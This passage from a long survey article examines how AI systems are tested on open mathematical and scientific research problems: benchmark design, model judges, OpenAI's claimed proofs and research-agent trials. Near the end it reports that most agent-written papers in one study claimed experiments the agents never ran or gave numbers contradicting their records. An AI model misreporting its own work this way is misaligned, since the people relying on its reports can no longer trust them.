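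Epoch AI marked ζ(5), the most important of the five solved problems, as solved even though the solution was a proof, with a Lean version, and not in the form that the verifier checks. Accepting it was sensible, but the case shows that a system can solve the mathematical problem and still fail the automatic test.

Another worry is that a company could solve a problem by running a fairly ordinary search method on a supercomputer for a month. The designers raised this objection themselves in January. Epoch AI chose problems that seemed unlikely to yield to brute force alone, but acknowledged that nobody had tried industrial-scale computing on most of them. It promised to take the division of labour into account when interpreting solutions. Litt also expects that people will have to judge afterwards whether a record came from a new idea or from more computing.

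Developers can also train models on whatever a program can score. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers to anyone, and as of July OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem. Training against a verifier is less harmful than training on an exam, because there is no answer to memorise and a correct object would still be a discovery. But a model trained this way might improve only at finding objects. Epoch AI acknowledged from the start that AI systems may be unusually well suited to checkable problems, in which case progress on them would be weak evidence of progress in the rest of mathematics. The ζ(5) proof is some evidence against this, although people helped produce it.

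## UQ and OpenConjecture: open questions sampled in bulk

A mathematician can't predict from the five solved problems on Epoch AI's list whether an AI system would solve their own question. An editorial board chose the problems on that list for their importance, and reports of other successes usually leave out the failures, as Tao complained about the Erdős problems.

The remedy is to choose a sample of questions in advance and report the result for every one. Jenne and colleagues built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from new papers, because, they argue, the well-known breakthroughs give an incomplete picture of what models can do and what it costs. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project with a fixed list, started from a different concern, that exams are hard but artificial, while the questions people really ask chatbots are mostly easy.

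### UQ: unanswered questions from Stack Exchange

UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", is a set of 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. A team led from Stanford released it in August 2025. The team collected about three million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites, then used fixed rules to keep the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had attracted enough views and votes.

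Next, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, assessed the question and the answer. A question was kept only if o4-mini rated it clear, solvable in principle and objective. o4-mini also had to estimate at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and at most a 70% chance that an expert could find the answer. Human reviewers chose the final 500 from the 7,685 questions that remained.

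One of them, listed in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, concerns the largest possible volume of a solid with flat faces whose edge lengths add up to 1. A regular tetrahedron has a volume of about 0.00055, a cube about 0.00058, and a triangular prism with nine equal edges about 0.00059. Comparing a few solids like this takes minutes, but a full answer requires a proof that no other solid has a larger volume.

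UQ's questions are harder than the average unanswered question because its filters removed most of those GPT-4o could probably answer. As on the Erdős list, some of the remaining questions may have stayed open only because nobody with the right knowledge looked at them, or because finding the answer once required a long web search.

### Ten correct answers

The questions had no answer key, so the team first screened answers with a model judge in three stages. The judge first inferred the question from the answer and compared it with the real one, to catch answers that addressed a different question. It then checked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally decided whether the answer was correct and complete. It reconsidered its verdict several times at each stage, and one rejection was enough to fail the answer.

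OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with answers to 75 of the 500 questions (15%) passing the screen. People checked 46 of these answers and accepted four. For 144 questions, at least one model's answer passed. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of those questions and found correct ones for ten.

Together, the models therefore solved at least 2% of the questions. The true rate may have been higher, since 53 questions were still waiting for a reviewer and the screen had probably rejected some correct answers. Nie and colleagues also point out that an answer is easier to prove wrong than right, so wrong answers were probably overrepresented among the checked answers.

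These numbers are out of date, and even a later, undated version of the leaderboard lists only nine models, all from 2025. It adds GPT-5, whose answers passed the screen on 88 questions (17.6%), more than any other model's. But it lists no human-verified solutions by GPT-5, and the total number of verified solutions is still ten. The leaderboard does not show how many of the 88 answers anyone has checked, so GPT-5's lack of verified solutions may only reflect a shortage of reviewers.

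### OpenConjecture: a random draw

OpenConjecture collects conjectures from new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv, without filtering for popularity or difficulty. A program extracts them every week, and GPT-5 Mini labels whether the paper poses each one as an open problem. The snapshot of 21 June 2026 contained 3,030 conjectures with that label. Jenne and colleagues dropped those from papers without a primary classification in mathematics, and a second check by GPT-5.4 removed 337 more. To sample the remaining 1,924, they drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so papers with many conjectures had no extra weight.

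Three OpenAI models tried the conjectures in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the earlier attempts. The first prompt asked for a proof, a counterexample or an admission that the conjecture was unresolved, and warned that a claimed solution with a gap was far worse than an honest failure.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Claimed proofs | Claimed counterexamples | Median cost |
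|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

By these medians, a conjecture that went through all three passes cost about $3. The first model could search the web. It made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some of its answers looked more like literature reviews than attempts at a proof, so the team switched search off for the later passes.

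A fresh copy of the model that had produced each solution then reviewed it. The reviewing copies accepted 84% of the 125 claimed solutions, or about 105, which is just over half of the 200 conjectures. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating this as a solve rate, because no expert checked the mathematics. The 200 conjectures are a sound denominator for a solve rate, but the number of correct solutions is unknown.

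### Which conjectures fell

The models claimed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes were "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. Very simple graphs refuted two conjectures in combinatorics, and one of those graphs was a ring of five points. The trivial group, which has only one element, refuted a conjecture in number theory. The models often listed amendments that would rescue such a conjecture. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples required a less obvious construction. These classifications also came from models.

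Some of the proofs were not new either. For nine of them, a revision of the original paper or a later paper had already settled the conjecture, although three of the nine proofs included an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost directly from known results.

So a conjecture in a new paper is often a question that nobody has seriously tried to answer, perhaps because its authors expected further work to settle it. An AI system's performance on a random sample of such questions is a fair guide for a mathematician who has just written one down, but a poor guide for someone whose question several experts have already failed to answer.

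It is also hard to predict which conjectures will be solved. A model had scored each one in advance on how likely it was to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that later received a claimed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Failed attempts contained a median of five to eight statements with proofs and often looked nearly finished, but longer attempts were no more likely to lead to success in the next pass. Still, seven of the 11 proofs in the third pass built on earlier attempts.

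### How often judges agree with experts

The Ramanujan Challenge offers a better test of model judges on research mathematics, because people graded the same proofs as the models. It ran in July and August 2026, and anyone could enter with any tools. The organisers received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani and colleagues analysed 137 submissions to the eight questions with known answers. Human reviewers rated 54 of these proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed.

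Each of the eight questions received at least two correct proofs, although leading models had solved none of them in one-shot runs when the challenge opened. One of the two open conjectures, an integral formula for 4π²/85, received a correct proof in Lean, and the other is still open. The entrants chose which problems to submit and how much to guide their AI tools, so 54 out of 137 is not any system's solve rate.

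Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna then graded the same submissions. A prompt of a few lines asked for separate verdicts on the proof and the code, with a brief reason for each. Sonnet agreed with the human verdict on 73.7% of the proofs and Luna on 59.1%. The models were much worse at grading code, where their agreement averaged 54.2%, exactly what a judge would get by calling every program "partial".

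The judges marked down 28.4% of the correct proofs and passed about 12% of the faulty ones. To help them, Sorani and colleagues added AI-written summaries of the proof and the code, test results from running the code, and a list of conflicts between the proof and the code. The judges then passed about 8% of the faulty proofs but marked down 35.8% of the correct ones. The extra material made them stricter about proofs without making them more accurate, but it improved their grading of code.

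The human verdicts are an imperfect standard because only one person graded each part of a submission, after reading AI summaries of its possible faults and sometimes with help from OpenAI's Codex. The graders may therefore have made some of the same mistakes as the judges, which would raise the agreement between them.

Judges do better when they have a correct solution to compare with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave five models olympiad proofs along with a reference solution. The best four agreed with human pass/fail decisions in 84% to 88% of cases. One of them, the freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. But unsolved problems have no reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that, without one, smaller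 models were up to about 10% less accurate than the leading ones and up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

A model's skill at solving problems doesn't reliably predict its skill at judging answers. In UQ's tests, o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was a better judge. Judges also overrated answers from their own model family. The ranking of models changed with the judge, so a leaderboard based on a weak judge can put the wrong model first.

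### Errors that judges miss

The wrong answers that passed UQ's screen often cited invented references. The judge did not search the web, so it could not look them up.

Small errors in definitions are also hard to catch, especially in a long proof. For example, *GTBench* (2026), a test on graduate-level graph theory, reports that human experts attributed the errors on one topic to hallucination, while the model judge attributed the errors in the same answers to a wrong algorithm.

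*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested judges on research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The judges missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even when the findings from eight runs on each paper were combined. They also reported several other faults per paper that matched no known correction, though some of these may have been real.

A judge can also approve a correct answer to the wrong question, as Aletheia did with most of its technically correct answers to Erdős problems. Jenne and colleagues had their reviewer check only whether a counterexample refuted the conjecture as written, and used a separate prompt to check whether the conjecture's authors had plausibly meant to exclude that case.

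Stricter instructions cause the opposite error, where the checker rejects correct proofs. The checking agent in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* did this mostly because the proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated.

### Why most accepted proofs can be wrong

Even a judge that makes few mistakes can pass more wrong proofs than right ones if most of the proofs are wrong. Suppose that 2% of submitted proofs are right, and that a judge passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proofs, 200 are right and 9,800 are wrong. The judge passes 190 right proofs and 490 wrong ones, so the share of passed proofs that are right is

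(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 28%.

In the Ramanujan Challenge, 39% of all the proofs were correct, as were about 80% of the proofs the judges accepted. If only 2% of all the proofs had been correct and the judges had the same error rates, 11% of the accepted proofs would have been correct.

This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Nie and colleagues tested their judges on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions. The most selective combination, which used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct verdict 85.4% of the time. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 87%, because only 13% of the answers were right. The combination was still useful, since 40% of the answers it passed were right, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers.

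### What a second judge adds

Suppose a second judge with the same error rates checks the 680 proofs that the first one passed. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it passes about 181 of the correct proofs and 25 of the incorrect ones, which raises the share of passed proofs that are correct from 28% to 88%.

The improvement is much smaller if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. If each judge passes a wrong proof with probability p, the probability that both pass it is

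p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.05, and the same correlation for mistakes on right proofs, the 10,000 proofs come out as follows:

| Correlation between errors | Right proofs that both judges pass | Wrong proofs that both judges pass | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 181 | 25 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 181 | 71 | 72% |
| 0.34 | 184 | 183 | 50% |
| 0.56 | 186 | 285 | 39% |
| 1 | 190 | 490 | 28% |

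The value 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a product-labelling task, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. Neither study used mathematical proofs, so the table is only a rough guide, but it does show that using a second judge from another company may not make its errors independent of the first's.

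Adding more judges doesn't help much either. A standard estimate of the number of independent votes from n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the average correlation between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families judging whether one sentence follows from another, which gives about 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

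Weaker models' errors are less correlated with those of the leading models, but weaker models are also wrong more often. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, freely downloadable ones. Yet a majority vote of 11 mixed judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A Lean proof or a separate calculation is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on another model's reading of the same text.

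OpenConjecture's reviewers were copies of the models whose work they checked, so there is little reason to expect their judgments to be independent. Their 84% acceptance rate is also consistent with very different shares of correct solutions. If they passed 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, about 88% of the 125 claimed solutions were correct. If they passed the same share of correct solutions but 60% of wrong ones, the figure drops to 69%.

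Experts could narrow this range without reading every solution. If they refereed a random 30 of the roughly 105 accepted solutions and found 24 correct, they could estimate that about 80% of those accepted were right, give or take 12 percentage points. They would also need to read the 20 or so rejected solutions, since the Ramanujan judges marked down more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

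## OpenAI's October 2026 release: hundreds of claimed solutions from one unreleased model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could use. It grouped them into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A computer has checked many of the proofs, but outsiders don't know which problems the model failed to solve. OpenConjecture's random sample has the opposite weakness, because the number of correct solutions is unknown.

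OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an answer to the roughly 90-year-old question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. According to the model's proof, a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning it reaches a point where the equations stop making sense. By 21 September, OpenAI claimed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* to have solved more than 100 other open problems.

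### Few of these problems are small

The most celebrated result of 6 October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros other than the negative even integers have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had proved only that these real parts lie between 0 and 1, excluding a thin region at each edge that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This would imply that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that for a human, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

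Another paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Leech and colleagues point out that no one had confirmed either result by 10 October. They also count apparent solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, although AI models made that ranking.

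Specialists had the same impression of their own fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu writes that the group theory section included almost all the major open problems he knew. He had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, without success. These problems are much harder than First Proof's lemmas.

### From 4,000 problems to a solve rate

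OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, promises statistics on the number of attempted problems but doesn't state the number. The repository with the manuscripts puts it at roughly 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The solve rate then depends on what counts as a solution:

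| What counts | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any claimed result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company chose the 4,000 problems. It says it expanded these tests because the model had reached the top of its existing mathematical benchmarks, but this does not explain how it picked the new problems. The choice can greatly affect the solve rate. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a solve rate of 45%. Weaker OpenAI models also claimed to solve more than half of OpenConjecture's sample. Presumably, either the 4,000 problems were much harder on average or OpenAI applied a stricter standard before publishing a claim.

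If OpenAI's model produced wrong proofs for some of the other 3,600 or so problems, and the company filtered them out, other users would have to do the same filtering themselves. The prompt, which thezvi quotes in part in *New Math from OpenAI*, told the model that even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". OpenConjecture's prompt, by contrast, discouraged doubtful claims.

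The computation figure also covers only the successes. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used the same amount, the whole run used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 per published result and 51 per claimed full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result. Including failures on the same assumption raises this more than tenfold, to between $1,100 and $10,800, though even the upper figure is modest for a major theorem.

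Some headline results also fall outside these averages. OpenAI says it used a fixed procedure for most of the results, but not for the zeta function paper or for a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry. People also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. The paper therefore isn't an example of what three hours of computation can produce.

### What a Lean certificate proves

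A complete Lean proof rules out the invented theorems and vague steps that First Proof's referees kept finding. It would also rule out the kind of sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts on 7 October. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi.

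But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If whoever writes this in Lean forgets the words "greater than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of that statement, but the conjecture would remain unproved.

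The risk of such a slip depends on the formal statement, which can be short even when the proof is very long. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library. Leech and colleagues see little room for error in it and link to an outside replication of the check. For the release as a whole, they noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

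A certificate also doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof with the paper and published its findings on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team showed that the code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

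If OpenAI is right, the theorem stands, but the certificate covers only one of the two proofs, and people have been trying to read the other. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page paper was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

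Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the result is new or important. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians who met in late October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the formal libraries.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also didn't release computing times for individual problems.

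OpenAI had received advice to disclose more. In September, it set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel urged AI companies to publish the model, prompts and computation behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, AGMAI goes further and asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

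OpenAI responds that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release the model responsibly, though it has given no date. It presents the ten summaries as a step towards transparency, but does not explain in its announcement why it left out the other prompts or the list of failed problems.

The missing prompts matter because OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. The Navier–Stokes proof, by comparison, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the single-agent claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

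Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The repository's total gives an overall failure rate of about 91%, so he is only partly right about the second point. But without a list of the failures, readers can't calculate the rate for a particular field, such as group theory or geometry.

### Further claims on 26 October

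Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced three more results and released each in a different way. It published the mathematical one, a proof of Christopher Sogge's 1991 conjecture that, roughly, waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the model produced the final proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day.

The proof would also settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though such a set can have zero volume. Mathematicians had proved this for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI's release of 6 October included a claimed proof for four.

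The second result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns logical puzzles with n yes-or-no variables and conditions that each involve at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the hypothesis says that every algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. OpenAI claims to have an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and that also counts all the solutions.

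Most computer scientists believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers rely on it. OpenAI published the model's output and a Lean proof, and asked a group of experts to verify and explain the work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, two of the group's leaders, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped propose the hypothesis in 1999. They are well placed to judge whether the formal statement is the right one. AGMAI nevertheless advised against giving selected people priority access, because a company can benefit from their reputation and may be biased in choosing them.

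### Yang–Mills: a valid proof of too weak a theorem

OpenAI at first published no proof of the third result, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium Prize problem about this theory requires proving that it exists as consistent mathematics, without approximations, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved existence, and announced related results on quarks and on "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics".

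OpenAI says that the model wrote its Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and that the company waited for the Lean version, finished on 16 October. It then left the release to five physicists under David Gross. They kept the 1,147-page proof private while they reviewed it, and on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem, they declared themselves satisfied. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the written proof, which they did "not claim to fully understand", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.

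They released the rest on 25 November, after much criticism, and reported two faults. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The five wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

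The first fault is a far more serious case of the danger in the twin prime example. Lean had accepted the proof, and only people who knew what Yang–Mills theory should look like noticed that the theorem proved less than the announcement claimed. This supports the physicists' argument for a check before release. But their secrecy also meant that nobody else could test OpenAI's public claims for a month. They have since said that they will not delay any more releases before the physics community has discussed a policy.

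In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit calls the release a publicity stunt and rejects even the corrected claim that the work solves half of the prize problem. His most specific objection is that the "unified completion of the Standard Model" has nothing to do with the Standard Model, because the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field and no mechanism to break its symmetry. If he is right, OpenAI's description is wrong even if the proof is valid. Gross's group has not endorsed this material and marks it as unassessed.

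Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the prize problem, called the existence proof a "very important milestone". He said it builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, which was very complicated but had no obvious obstacle. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He expects the mass gap to be much harder because there is no comparable earlier work to draw on.

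### Is this a measurement?

The number of results and the Lean certificates together establish that OpenAI has a system that can prove major new theorems. A valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. Even if half of the roughly 156 certificates were for the wrong theorem, about 78 would remain. Hidden human help is unlikely, since OpenAI's staff would have had to supply ideas for hundreds of problems across mathematics in under six weeks. Forgotten solutions, which accounted for many of the early Erdős successes, are also less likely for problems that whole fields were working on.

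The model uses existing ideas, sometimes in surprising places. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another, in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". People were also getting close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its proof.

The critics are right that these results don't measure how often the model succeeds. Measuring that requires fixing the problems, the system and the budget in advance, and outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI fixed any of the three. The results may also come from different versions of the model, since the manuscripts' file names carry dates from 18 September to 7 October and OpenAI may have kept training it during those weeks.

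The total of 4,000 is still useful because it shows that the model had no publishable result on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. Readers could not have worked this out from the 722 manuscripts alone. By contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented its results in August as "a selection".

Bloom's list of 68 Erdős conjectures for Epoch AI gives a fairer indication of the success rate, because OpenAI did not choose the problems. By 29 October, 25% of them had solutions. That is an upper limit on the share OpenAI's model solved, because others solved some of them. Nobody outside the company knows how many attempts the model made. OpenAI could make the success rate clearer, without giving anyone access to the model, by publishing the names of the roughly 3,600 problems on which it has no result.

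## Machine-learning research questions: unpublished papers and measurable targets

Unpublished failures can cast doubt on successes in machine learning, although they don't cast doubt on OpenAI's valid proofs. Most machine-learning results are claims based on experiments, for example that a new training method makes a model more honest. If a researcher tests 20 useless methods at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an improvement.

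There is also no proof for a computer to check. A referee has to judge whether the data suit the question, whether the comparison is fair and whether the conclusion follows. Two competent teams may reach different but defensible answers to the same question, so a withheld answer is less useful for grading than it is in mathematics.

Peer review is the usual way to judge the work, but it is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a set of papers to two committees, which each time disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

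Some tests avoid the problem by asking for experiments from published papers. *EXP-Bench*, first released in 2025, took 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agents of that time (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and reacting to the results) completed a whole working experiment in 0.5% of cases. Newer agents are much better at reproducing published work. But the paper supplies the question and usually the method, so these tests mainly measure engineering.

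### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test the rest of the research process. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The team's report, dated 10 August 2026, covers two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers' authors wrote the questions and gave no hints about promising approaches.

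The first question was whether a researcher can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. A persona is a stable style of behaviour that the model adopts, and the weights are the numbers it learned in training.

The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a detector that works without the correct answers for the new data, raising an alarm when accuracy drops but ignoring harmless changes in the data.

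Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for computing, full web access and six days, including a one-day extension. Each could also have AI tools review its drafts. The team intervened to fix a bug, grant the extension and ask for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice on the research questions.

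### Good engineering, weak research

Without help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed their first tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. The lack of an option to abstain may have encouraged this.

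An AI reviewer inside the harness never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it identified many of the faults the authors later found. The two agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
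| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper also proposed a simpler detector, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this detector scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

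David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute criticised the persona agent for choosing its five main traits by hand and measuring them mainly by counting typical words. The agent had trained the models on text typical of each trait, so the counts could rise without any deeper change in behaviour. Africa did consider one result significant. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

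In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper, and a different answer to the question could still have been good. The main risk of letting the original authors judge is that they may mark down an answer for differing from their own. That probably didn't change the verdict here, because the objections about word counts and hand-picked traits hold whatever approach one prefers.

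### What two rejections can support

To check whether the weaknesses came from OpenClaw or Opus, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset and reported a negative result honestly, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. So the weaknesses are not limited to one model or harness.

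Two questions are far too few to estimate a solve rate. A system able to answer half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the count because they show how each attempt went wrong, and similar mistakes appear in all three runs. They support the claim that the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project and still fail at the research. They don't show how often this happens or whether it holds for easier questions.

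The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could judge. They also did not test the strongest model available, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research.

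### Fifteen more questions and no passes

A larger test in October 2026 included newer models. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Three of the 15 projects are in machine learning for science, and the others range from quantum computing to plasma physics. In one project, the agent must develop a method that chooses the next measurement in an automated experiment and reconstructs an unknown function faster than two existing methods.

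For each project, the scientist set conditions that a successful paper must meet, and the agents could read them in advance. Nine agents each wrote one paper per project. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

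No paper passed overall, partly because a single unmet condition fails the whole paper. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it graded its own papers along with the others. Favouritism could have inflated its lead on integrity, but it can't explain the lack of passes.

### Ten problems with a score

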